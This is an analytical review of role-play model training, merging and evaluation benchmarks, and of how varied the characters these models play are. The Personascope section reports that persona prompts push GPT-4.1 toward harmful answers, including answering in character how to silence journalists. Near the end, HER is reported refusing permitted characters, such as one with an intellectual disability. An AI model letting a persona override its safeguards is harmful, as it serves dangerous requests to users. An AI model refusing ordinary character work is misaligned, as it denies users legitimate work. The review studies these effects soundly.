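Sao10K published the settings for *L3.3 70B Euryale v2.3*, which fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with rank *r* = 128 and scaling parameter *α* = 16. Ordinary LoRA would give *s* = *α*/*r* = 0.125. Sao10K used the rank-stabilised variant, where *s* = *α*/√*r*, or about 1.41, so the same *A* and *B* have about eleven times the effect. At this rank, the adapter for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 2.1 million weights, about 3% of the matrix's 67 million.

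For an input *x*, the layer now produces *W₀x* + *sB*(*Ax*). The adapter reduces the 8,192 numbers in *x* to 128, and its correction to the layer's output depends only on those 128 numbers. The sailor and the nurse can still get different corrections because their inputs differ. The original weights still process all of *x*, including any information the adapter discards.

Whether an adapter is enough to restore persona range depends on what assistant tuning did to the model. If Lu and colleagues are right that tuning only loosely tethers the model to the Assistant, a small correction might restore many characters at once. An adapter is a less promising way to teach a model about people it never learned to imitate.

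### Training on fiction

Continued pretraining resumes the base model's original task on a narrower body of text, such as novels. Unlike role-play SFT, it uses no character card and computes the loss on every token, including narration. The model has to infer each speaker from the story so far. Because it gets no practice in following a card, it may become worse at doing so, and a maker would usually add SFT afterwards or merge the result with a model that follows instructions. Chai's fine-tuning of GPT-J on novels was an early use of fiction for this purpose.

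Preference training uses literature differently. *Gemma4 Gutenberg 31B* was trained to prefer literary passages to stock AI prose. Over 454 steps, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the literary passage rose from 18% to 91%. Its maker expects "a consistent literary lean", which is a risk for persona range. If the training rewards literary prose whoever is speaking, it pushes the sailor and the poet towards the same style, just as the reward for warmth made the sailor and the nurse alike.

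### Merging models

A model merge combines the weights of several fine-tunes without further training. Merging takes little compute, and hobbyists do it often. Hugging Face lists 23 merges that use Drummer's Cydonia v4.3, and PygmalionAI chose the prompt format of *Pygmalion-3 12B* partly to make merging easier.

The simplest method works with differences from a shared starting model *W₀*. If fine-tune *i* has weights *Wᵢ*, then

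$$\Delta_i = W_i - W_0, \qquad W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i$$

where *λᵢ* sets how much of each fine-tune's change to keep. Suppose that a gothic and a comic fine-tune both come from a model with three weights, each equal to 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gothic model | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Change in the comic model | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
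| Merged weights, *λ* = 0.5 for each | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Merged weights, *λ* = 1 for each | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Averaging a gothic fine-tune and a comic one keeps all of the change they share but only half of what each learned alone. Adding their changes in full preserves both specialities but doubles the shared part. If both fine-tunes learned from Claude, some of the shared part is probably Claude's manner. Averaging would then make that manner stronger relative to the gothic and comic elements, while adding would make it stronger outright.

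*MythoMax L2 13b*, a merge in a style popular in the Llama 2 period, combines its source models in proportions set separately for each tensor (block of weights). The aim was to combine one model's understanding at the input with another's writing ability at the output.

MRockatansky, in *Anthology 31B*, warns that linear blending can dilute fine-tunes and result in generic text, and uses a method called Model Stock to combine three fine-tunes of Gemma 4. But Model Stock also begins with the average. It then moves the average back toward the starting model, keeping only a fraction *t* of the change:

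$$t = \frac{N\cos\theta}{1 + (N-1)\cos\theta}$$

Here *N* is the number of fine-tunes, and cos *θ* measures how closely their weight changes point in the same direction. With three fine-tunes and a cosine of 0.2, *t* is 0.43, and the merge keeps each fine-tune's change at about 14% of its strength, compared with 33% in a plain average. This reduction may well make the merge more stable, but it seems unlikely to keep three voices distinct.

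Some merges have several stages, such as *Gemma 4 Sphinsikus Chronist 31B*, which used three, with methods that include DARE-TIES. DARE randomly discards part of each fine-tune's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. When fine-tunes push a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the side with the larger total and drops the other. This stops the changes from cancelling out, but an unusual fine-tune can lose its contribution wherever the others' opposing changes have the larger total. For *Gemma 4 31B Isometry RP*, the maker's concern is instead that a fine-tune that changes the weights a lot can overwhelm the small adapters that supply most of the flavour.

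The ingredients also overlap. Both of these merges include Equinox, and MRockatansky's Storymaxxed models appear in both Anthology and Sphinsikus. Suppose that three models differ only in gloominess, with strengths of 0, 4 and 8, and that gloominess varies in proportion to the weights. Averaging each pair gives models with strengths of 2, 4 and 6, and averaging each pair of those gives 3, 4 and 5, so the gap between the most and least gloomy models falls from 8 to 4 to 2.

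This is a reason to expect repeated merging to make models more alike, but it isn't a measurement. A network's behavior doesn't depend on its weights in such a simple way, the original models remain available, and people keep training new ones. Merging may also widen the range of a single model. A merge of the gothic and comic models might play both a vampire and a clown better than either parent could, even as the available models become more alike.

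### What makers measure

*Gemma-4-31B-StyleTune*, a 2026 model by the maker of MythoMax, comes with some of the few numbers in this field. The maker trained only one of Gemma's 834 tensors, the output layer. This layer turns the network's internal state *h* into a score for every possible next token:

$$z = W_{\text{out}}\, h$$

On 200 role-play prompts, clichés fell from 1.23 to 0.52 per 100 words, and only 21.7% of the three-word phrases in the new replies also appeared in the original model's replies.

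This shows a large change of style, but not a wider range of characters. The second figure compares the model before and after training, so it would be just as low if the tuned model used the same new phrases for all 200 prompts. A test of range would compare different characters' replies within each model. The method also limits what could have improved, because *h* is the same as before at any point in a text. The tuned model therefore has no new information about how the sailor differs from the nurse, and can only express the existing difference in other words.

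For most other models, the evidence is users' opinions. One user Drummer quotes tried Cydonia in a group chat with a stubborn character, an obedient one and a shy one, and found that it kept their ways of speaking distinct. This is the right kind of test, but characters with such different temperaments are easy to keep distinct, and Drummer chose which comments to publish. The card for Artemis has similar praise, though Drummer says the model's first version may need some guidance to stay stable. *Nemo 12b RP Ink* includes testimonials and a joke about how bad its data is, but doesn't disclose the data.

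Some makers advertise a model's recognisable voice. PygmalionAI, for example, promotes *Eleusis-12B* as having "a distinct voice among its peers". A distinct voice adds variety for people who switch between models. But if the same voice comes through in every character, it is a house persona, and people who use only Eleusis get less variety.

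## How well role-play models hold a single character

Most tests of role-play models measure fidelity, or how closely one character's behaviour matches its description. Two of the main tests count mistakes. CoSER Test compares short scenes with the novels they come from, and MiniMax's Role-Play Bench checks for errors in long conversations like those on the company's companion apps.

### CoSER Test

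Wang and colleagues held back the final tenth of each book and drew 200 conversations from it. Half come from books that the CoSER models had not trained on at all. The model under test plays every character in a scene, but no character can read another's private thoughts. Other models choose the next speaker and describe the surroundings, and each scene lasts at most 20 turns.

A judge model reads the result and lists flaws under four headings: how human the characters seem, how well they match their cards, how well the story develops, and how closely it follows the book. Each flaw *f* has a severity *v* from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). For a scene of *T* turns, the score under each heading is

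$$s = 100 - 5\sum_f v_f + 1.5\,T$$

The last term compensates for the extra chances for mistakes in a longer scene. A 20-turn scene with six flaws, each of severity 3, scores 100 − 90 + 30 = 40.

Because the judge has the original scene, it can detect when a model playing Elizabeth Bennet rejects Darcy's second proposal, which she accepts in the novel. But a model can also lose points for changing the plot while staying in character. Twenty turns are also too few to reveal slow drift from the character.

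Scores also depend on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, GPT-4o scored 60.0 and CoSER-70B 59.1. Human raters, who compared seven models on 60 scenes, gave CoSER-70B 6.8 out of 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.2, and GPT-4o only 5.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours its own writing.

GPT-4o's preferences between models matched the raters' 69% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek-R1. BLEU, which measures how many phrases a text shares with the original dialogue, agreed with the raters 75% of the time. The raters could see the original scenes, so they may also have rewarded closeness to the book.

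### Role-Play Bench

MiniMax argues that people disagree about what makes a reply good but mostly agree about what makes it wrong. Its example is a tsundere, a stock anime character who hides affection behind coldness. If a user asks whether she likes them, she might scoff or insult them and stay in character. If she says she really does like them, MiniMax counts the reply as a failure.

The company sampled 100 character settings in Chinese and 100 in English, and ran a 100-turn conversation three times for each setting. The model under test plays both the character and the user, and a judge model scores only the character's side. The overall score has three parts:

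- Worlds (50%): repeated phrases, mixed languages, physically impossible events, confusion about who is who, and contradictions
- Stories (25%): monotonous sentences, stalled dialogue, vague content, repeated plots, abrupt turns, and breaking character
- Preferences (25%): failing to engage the user, ignoring them, speaking for them, or deflecting intimacy without good reason

This test can detect problems that take time to appear. MiniMax found that most models get worse after turn 20, which is where CoSER Test stops.

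However, it gives fidelity little weight. Breaking character is one of six equally weighted measures in Stories, so it determines about 4% of the overall score, although contradictions of the setting also count under Worlds. A model can score well largely by using pronouns correctly and not speaking for the user.

### The January 2026 results

In the HER paper, Du and colleagues compared 17 models on both tests, using Qwen3-235B as the judge for CoSER Test. The table shows eight of the models. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

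| Model | CoSER Test | Role-Play Bench | Stories part | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.4 | 76.6 | 82.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.8 | 75.6 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.1 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 89.5 |
| M2-her | 57.3 | 84.7 | 80.0 | 91.7 |
| HER | 53.1 | 65.7 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| CoSER-70B | 36.0 | 45.4 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 66.4 | 46.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.9 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 29.8 |

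General-purpose models lead on CoSER Test. MiniMax's M2-her leads on Role-Play Bench, but MiniMax built that test and co-wrote the paper. On the Stories part of the test, which includes variety, M2-her came fourth in the paper's comparison and fifth in MiniMax's announcement. Its lowest marks were for monotonous sentences (64) and stalled dialogue (68).

HER scored 30 points higher than Qwen3-32B on CoSER Test. This gain is hard to interpret because the paper labels the Qwen model as the base checkpoint but links to the tuned release. Du and colleagues also split their training and test data by chapter rather than by book, so HER had probably trained on other parts of the novels it was tested on.

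Most of HER's gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which alone raised its score to 50.9. Reinforcement learning then added two points on CoSER Test and seven on Role-Play Bench, but HER's score for staying in character barely changed (69.4 before and 69.0 after).

CoSER-70B did much worse in long conversations than its CoSER Test score suggests. It beat Qwen3-32B by 13 points on that test, which uses scenes from novels, but broke character more often than Qwen3-32B over 100-turn conversations. Its training conversations averaged only 13 turns, which may be part of the reason. But HER was trained on nearly the same conversations and stayed in character far better, so short training conversations can't be the whole explanation.

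The change of judge also affected the CoSER Test scores. GPT-4o and CoSER-70B scored about the same when GPT-4o was the judge. With the new judge, both scored far lower, and CoSER-70B led by eight points.

### Later results

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to combine, and researchers keep changing the set-up. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) uses 30 turns and a GPT-4o judge, while Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. *ACTOR* uses GPT-5.6-Luna and does not compare its absolute scores with the original ones. In that set-up, its preference training raised the overall scores of all three starting models without using any CoSER data.

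*MemRole* (2026) lists Claude 4.6 Opus at 62.1 on CoSER Test, almost the same as Claude 4.5 Opus. This may not be an independent measurement, because several of *MemRole*'s figures are nearly identical to HER's, and M2-her's scores appear almost unchanged under the name MiniMax-M2.5.

The human ratings in *MemRole* are more useful. On the project's own test scenes, people gave the dedicated role-play models HER and CoSER-70B 6.8 and 6.1 out of 10, and the general model Qwen3-32B 5.2. CoSER-70B's lead was small in head-to-head comparisons, where it won 42% of its matches and Qwen3-32B won 39% of its own.

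*RP-Bench*, a community leaderboard, includes newer general models, but its ratings are too uncertain to rank most of them. Kimi K2.6 has a rating of 1535, with an interval from 1329 to 1713. GLM 5.1 is eleven places lower at 1386, with an interval from 1182 to 1566.

### Prompting or training

If general models already hold a character well, role-play training may be unnecessary for that purpose. The case for training is strongest with small models. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models play ordinary people, using 1,000 personas drawn from blog posts. GPT-5.1 scored highest among the untuned models, at 3.96 out of 5, while the small model Qwen3-8B scored 3.36.

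The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,228 replies from the highest-scoring simulations, and then on 665 preference pairs. Its average score rose by 28%, passing GPT-4.1's. Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because the same evaluation system scored both the simulations used for training and the tuned model. That system's scores correlated at 0.68 with human ratings, so the model could have learned to satisfy preferences that human raters don't share.

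For larger models, the best evidence against special training comes from *Personascope*, a 2026 test by Berczi, Kim and colleagues. They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort in several ways and scored how fully it adopted the identity, from 0 to 1. The score reflects whether the model introduces itself as Voldemort and whether it stays in role when told to drop the character and say what it really is. They also measured how far the persona shifts the model toward harmful answers.

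| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Depth of adoption | Shift toward harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt telling it to speak in his voice and stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| The prompt "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |

A short prompt therefore matched or beat fine-tuning on depth. The result held when the researchers reworded the prompt and when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4.1 as judge. The longer prompt directly tells the model to do what the test rewards, but the name alone, with no instruction to stay in character, also beat fine-tuning.

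The second measure shows that a model can claim a character's name without fully playing the character. The version that learned from examples introduced itself as Voldemort but then gave a standard refusal when the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, while the prompted version answered in Voldemort's voice.

The comparison with fine-tuning covers one model and two personas, Voldemort and Stalin. The fine-tuning was also narrow, unlike CoSER's training on thousands of characters, so the study doesn't show that a prompt can replace role-play training in general. Some models also respond less readily to a persona prompt. With the longer Voldemort prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is a likely reason for Claude's lower score.

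Yet Claude 4.5 Opus, a larger model from the same company, scored highest of all on CoSER Test and on staying in character. The two results are compatible because *Personascope* lowers a model's score for admitting to being an AI when asked directly, and a model that plays characters well can still answer that question honestly.

### The case that prompted characters are fragile

A reader who doubted the *Personascope* post's result pointed to earlier work on character training. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained three small assistant models to take on 11 personalities, such as sarcastic, poetic and remorseful. For each personality, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements of character. A larger model answered questions in that character, and preference training taught the small model to favour those answers over its own ordinary ones. They then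 had the small model write about its own character and hold conversations with itself, and trained it on that text.

The researchers tested how well the personalities held up by adding instructions, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personalities each reply came from. Models given a personality only through a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models' personalities were the most recognisable on average.

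In another test, the original assistant wrote the first reply, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, where 1 means perfect identification, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 with preference training alone. This matters for character platforms because a reply that slips into the assistant's manner becomes context for the next one.

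Model size may partly explain the disagreement. Maiya and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the sceptical reader wondered whether larger models follow prompts better. The training also differed, since *Personascope* didn't test the two-stage method. A fair comparison would apply each kind of training to the same large model, then test each version with the same attempts to make it break character.

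Character training changes a model's default, which suits a company that wants one dependable assistant. Maiya and colleagues made a separate adapter for each personality. A platform with millions of characters needs a model it can steer from one character to another, and a default that resists change could make the next character harder to play.

### Famous and invented characters

A model might play Voldemort well because it has read about him many times, rather than because it can follow a description. To test this, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, had five general-purpose models each play 109 characters from well-known films and shows and 102 that language models had invented. Every character had a profile of about 600 words in the same 28-field format.

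In PersonaGym's single-question interviews, scores for famous and invented characters differed by at most 0.07 on the five-point scale. In scenes scored by CoSER's method, all five models did slightly better with the invented characters, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, but only the largest difference, for DeepSeek-V3.2, was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that what a model already knows about a famous character can compete with the profile and scene it is given.

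They also swapped personal details, including identifying ones, between famous and invented profiles. Scores changed by less than 0.2 points on PersonaGym and by about one point or less on the CoSER scale. When given a full profile, these models therefore seem to rely mainly on its contents.

Recall can still help. A user who writes only "You are Lord Voldemort" depends on it entirely, and Jun and colleagues did not test descriptions this brief. They also wrote new scenes and left out the score for following the original story, whereas on the standard CoSER Test, a model that remembers the book can gain points by reproducing what happens next.

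Jun and colleagues found that a character's morality affects how faithfully models play it much more than its fame does. In *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), average fidelity also varied with morality, falling from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains.

### What fidelity scores leave out

CoSER Test and Role-Play Bench both score conversations separately and then average the results. If *dᵢ* is the set of cards for conversation *i* and *xᵢ* is what the model wrote, the result has the form

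$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(d_i, x_i)$$

No term in the score compares one conversation with another. Suppose a model has both the nurse and the sailor respond to every hard question with a pause, a small joke and a confession. The sailor's card describes him as gruff, but a gruff man may pause, joke and occasionally confess, so a judge who reads only his scene has little reason to deduct points. The same is true for the nurse. If the model gave this habit to all 200 characters in a test, the average score might not fall.

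Role-Play Bench's measures of variety don't show whether characters differ from one another, because they track repetition within a conversation. A model could vary the sailor's sentences and plots for 100 turns, and vary the nurse's in exactly the same way. Maiya and colleagues' classifier comes closer, since it has to tell 11 personalities apart. But it can do this from obvious signs, such as rhyme in the poetic assistant and apologies in the remorseful one, even if the two are otherwise alike. A model can therefore score well on all these tests while its characters closely resemble one another.

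## Whether a whole cast of characters becomes more varied

To measure population diversity, researchers have to ask many characters the same questions and compare their answers. Xiao and colleagues did this in *The Chameleon's Limit* for eight models, four of them role-play models. In both of the model families they compared, the role-play models covered less of the range of human personality than the assistants did. The finding is narrow because it depends on one questionnaire and, in one of the two families, on a single measure.

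### A cast of 1,144

Each character in the study is a list of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies, medical history and personality. Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations and discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept combinations that were unlikely but possible, as a stress test.

Every model played all 1,144 remaining characters in three tasks:

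- Personality: the BFI-44, a standard questionnaire of 44 statements about oneself, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). It measures the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
- Moral judgement: 131 dilemmas, with a rating from 1 to 5 for which of two actions is better.
- Self-introduction: three separate texts in which the character describes itself to a stranger.

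Human answers were available only for the personality task. They came from 2,058 people in the United States who had taken the same questionnaire for another study.

### Four measures of variety

A character's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, where characters who answer alike lie close together. The characters form one cloud of points in this space, and the people form another.

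Coverage is the share of people who have at least one character near them. For each person *hⱼ*, let *r_k(hⱼ)* be the distance to the *k*-th nearest other person. With *N* people and characters *gᵢ*,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\min_i \lVert h_j - g_i \rVert \le r_k(h_j)\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 if some character falls within that distance and 0 if none does.

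The Hopkins statistic measures clumping. The researchers pick random locations in the region the characters occupy and record the distance *a* from each location to the nearest character. They also pick random characters and record the distance *b* from each to its nearest neighbour. Then

$$H = \frac{\sum a}{\sum a + \sum b}$$

A value of 0.5 means the characters are scattered at random. If they sit in tight clumps, *b* is small and *H* approaches 1.

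Local intrinsic dimension, which Xiao and colleagues call complexity, estimates how many independent ways a character differs from those around it. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and in *D* dimensions it multiplies them by 2 to the power *D*. The estimate for a character uses the distances *r₁* to *r_k* to its *k* nearest neighbours:

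$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

A cast can score well on coverage but badly on this measure, because characters arranged along a long, winding line can be close to most people and still vary along only one dimension.

The effective answer range is simpler. If a fraction *p_c* of the characters choose option *c* on a question, then

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

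This is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 5 when all five options are equally popular. CoSER-Llama-8B, the smaller CoSER model, shows how it works. Its characters chose the midpoint for 83.7% of their answers and otherwise chose only 1 or 5. If those two shared the remaining 16.3% equally, the range would be

$$E = \frac{1}{0.837^2 + 0.0815^2 + 0.0815^2} \approx 1.4$$

So the model used little more than one of its five options. The reported figure, 1.36, differs slightly because it is the average of the ranges for each of the 44 questions.

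| Personality task | Coverage | Complexity | Hopkins | Answer range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 |
| M2-her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 |
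| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 |

No model resembles the human population on all four measures. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, has the highest coverage but about half the human complexity. When Xiao and colleagues increased the cast from 50 to 1,100 characters, the models gained little coverage or complexity. Turning off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning left its coverage at 0.64, so the problem doesn't seem to come from the reasoning.

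### Before and after role-play training

CoSER-Llama-8B allows the cleanest comparison because its makers trained it directly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the other three measures also moved away from the human values. The Hopkins statistic of 0.91 means a random location was about ten times as far from the nearest character as the characters were from one another, compared with about 1.3 times for people.

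The Qwen comparison is between Qwen3-32B, CoSER-Qwen-32B and HER-32B. Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate HER-32B after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. Coverage fell from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B to 0.56 for CoSER-Qwen-32B and 0.38 for HER-32B. Complexity fell from 5.1 to 4.6, then rose to 6.8.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that role-play training narrows the population. This is fair for CoSER-Qwen, which got worse on all four measures. But HER is closer than Qwen3-32B to people on clumping, complexity and answer range, and further away only on coverage. Its characters apparently spread out more, but into combinations of answers that few Americans give. That is a loss for a researcher simulating an American survey, who needs coverage, but perhaps not for a novelist, who may be happy with characters who would be rare in a survey.

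The Qwen chain also has two weaknesses. CoSER-Qwen is a stand-in for HER's earlier stage, so differences between the two may come from their supervised training rather than from reinforcement learning. HER's starting point is uncertain. Du and colleagues name the base checkpoint in their description of the experiments, but their abstract and the model's Hugging Face card, *HER-RL* (2026), name the tuned release. If HER started from the base model, the fall from 0.64 to 0.38 combines the effect of role-play training with the effect of having no earlier assistant training.

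### Why the characters form clumps

The character descriptions may cause some of the clumping. Each one states the character's Big Five traits as low, neutral or high, and the questionnaire measures the same five traits. A model that used only those labels would produce at most 3⁵ = 243 kinds of answer sheet, varying along five dimensions, whatever the characters' jobs and countries. Seven of the eight models have a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3, about what this shortcut would produce.

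This explanation is an inference from the design. Even if it is right, a good simulation would include the differences found between real people with the same level of extraversion, who vary in how talkative, assertive or cheerful they are. But a character card with a life story and no trait labels might produce less clumping. The comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model received the same descriptions.

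Longer descriptions may not help either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes to persona descriptions moved the models' representations of different personas closer together. Prompt length alone did not explain the effect, which the paper attributes to interference between attributes. In its comparisons with human data, the groups that disagreed most in real life were often not those whose simulated members disagreed most. A creator who adds a tenth trait to the sailor's card to set him apart from the nurse may therefore get less contrast than expected.

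### Fidelity and exaggeration

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the models that follow their characters most closely produce the most human-like casts. They defined fidelity as the rank correlation *ρ* between the trait level in a character's description and its score on the questionnaire. They measured exaggeration with Cohen's *d*, the gap between high and low characters divided by the typical spread *s* within each group:

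$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

If the high-extraversion characters average 4.8 and the low ones 1.2, with a spread of 0.26 in each group, *d* is about 13.8. The characters are then caricatures, with almost no variation within each group. Qwen3-32B's actual average *d* is 13.7.

| Personality task | Fidelity (*ρ*) | Exaggeration (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 7.8 |
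| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| M2-her | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 |

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 has a *d* above 6. Xiao and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. A model can easily raise its fidelity score by pushing extraverts and introverts to opposite ends of the scale, because that keeps every extravert ranked above every introvert.

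They compare these values with group differences in human personality, which usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and note that psychologists already call 2 "huge". That comparison is too harsh, because the human groups weren't chosen for being high or low on the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve and the population is split into thirds by score, the top and bottom thirds differ by a *d* of about 4.1. By that standard, Qwen3-32B still exaggerates by a factor of three, but CoSER-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B don't exaggerate.

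The same calculation shows that the trade-off isn't mathematically necessary. In the divided population, the rank correlation between the third a person belongs to and their score is √(8/9), or 0.94, which equals Qwen3-32B's fidelity. A cast could therefore follow its descriptions just as well with less than a third of the exaggeration, although these models' casts don't.

Fidelity is also a poor predictor of coverage. Qwen3-32B and HER have almost the same fidelity, but their coverage is 0.64 and 0.38. Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are also almost equal in fidelity, but their coverage is 0.80 and 0.16. In this study, high fidelity comes with less variety among characters who share a trait. On a role-play platform, this would mean that the shy characters are reliably shy but all express it in the same way.

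### How the characters introduce themselves

The results of role-play training look different in free text. To find shared templates, Xiao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 500 introductions from each model and replaced the names and numbers with placeholders, so that "My name is Anna and I am 34" and "My name is Boris and I am 60" become identical. They also measured complexity again, using a numerical summary of each text's meaning.

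For consistency, they used the intra-class correlation (ICC). Let *B* be the variation between characters and *W* the variation among the three introductions by the same character, both as mean squares. Then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + 2W}$$

The ICC is the share of variation that comes from who is speaking rather than chance. The researchers averaged it over seven features, including length, vocabulary variety, hedging and emotional words.

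| Self-introductions | Openings with the commonest template | Complexity | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9% | 16.6 | 0.33 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 20.5% | 21.4 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 1.4% | 19.5 | 0.23 |
| HER-32B | 1.3% | 25.5 | 0.22 |
| M2-her | 2.1% | 26.5 | 0.17 |

One in five of CoSER-Llama-8B's openings shares a template, about seven times the rate of its starting model. In the Qwen family, by contrast, the role-play models' openings are more varied than Qwen3-32B's. Complexity was higher in CoSER-Llama-8B than in Llama-3.1-8B, and higher in HER than in Qwen3-32B. On this task, role-play training doesn't clearly make the cast of characters less varied.

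A model can vary its characters' opening lines and still use one template for the rest. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B score almost the same for variety of openings, but after the first sentence Llama-3.1-8B fills the same eleven slots in a fixed order, from name and age through job, hobbies and religion to a closing recap. Its character Pierre, a 62-year-old electrician in France, describes his health, his gardening and his patriotism, then concludes that he is a good person at heart. Qwen3-30B-A3B gives a comparable character, an electrician in Chennai, a life story with an absent father, a late husband and an old arrest.

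The ICC is lower in every role-play model than in its comparison model. The texts vary more, but a smaller share of the variation comes from differences between characters. A model that writes the sailor a long, gloomy introduction on one attempt and a short, cheerful one on the next adds variety without making him easier to tell from the nurse.

However, surface counts may understate how much character a text contains. M2-her often skips the introduction and acts out a scene. One of its characters glances up, goes back to counting seedlings, and remarks that after twenty years of marriage his wife is still waiting for proper answers. The scene doesn't reveal his politics or social class, but he is a recognisable person. Xiao and colleagues also used keywords to count how often introductions stated the assigned attributes. Across all models, 89% mentioned gender, 86% country, 57% politics,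 30% age and 23% social class. M2-her had the lowest average rate, partly because it conveys character through scenes instead of stating attributes.

HER sometimes refused to play a character. It declined one with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotypes, and rejected an uneducated, neurotic and disagreeable accountant as contradictory. Xiao and colleagues interpret the second refusal as reflecting a stereotype about accountants. Such refusals remove some of the least conventional characters from the cast.

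### A questionnaire is not a scene

Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from a task that role-play models rarely see in training. The personality test's system prompt describes the model as "a helpful assistant" acting out a persona. The instructions call for a single digit from 1 to 5, and characters in novels seldom rate themselves this way. CoSER models tend to answer personality questionnaires briefly or decline to answer, so choosing "neither agree nor disagree" 84% of the time may be another way of declining.

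The same model gets the opposite result in an interview. In *InCharacter*, a personality test for role-play models, characters answer open questions. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) explains that an evaluator model then assigns the personality scores, whereas in a self-report test the character picks a number itself. Wang and colleagues found that CoSER-8B matched its characters on 75.8% of individual traits, compared with 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. It got the whole personality right for 21.9% of characters, compared with 15.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

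These scores measure fidelity to well-known characters, not variety, but a model that gave almost every character the same middling personality would be unlikely to gain eleven points. *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) cites earlier evidence that self-report answers can conflict with the personality a role-play model shows. So although the collapse in CoSER-Llama-8B's questionnaire answers is real, users may not notice it in conversation.

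The human reference sample is American. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because a worldwide population would be even harder to cover. But the sample could also understate the model's coverage, because the characters come from six countries, including Nigeria and Brazil. If a model plays a Nigerian so well that her answers differ from those of any American, she adds nothing to its measured coverage.

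The study includes no large proprietary assistants such as Claude or GPT, and Xiao and colleagues left out base models because they don't reliably follow an instruction to play someone. The results therefore can't show how much variety assistant tuning had already removed, or whether role-play training brings a model closer to its base. They show only that further training on characters did not close the gap in variety between people and models that were already assistants.

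### Variety or noise

On their project page, Xiao and colleagues describe M2-her's population as rich but located in a non-human region. The model may instead have been answering the questionnaire almost at random. This is an inference from the numbers, and the study does not test it.

Several of M2-her's results are consistent with random answers. Random answers would give an answer range of 5, and M2-her's is 4.49. Its Hopkins statistic of 0.50 is the value for random scatter, and its complexity is far above the human level. Random answers would also explain the coverage of 0.06. A character answering at random would often agree that she is both talkative and quiet, which few people do, so her answers would be far from any real person's.

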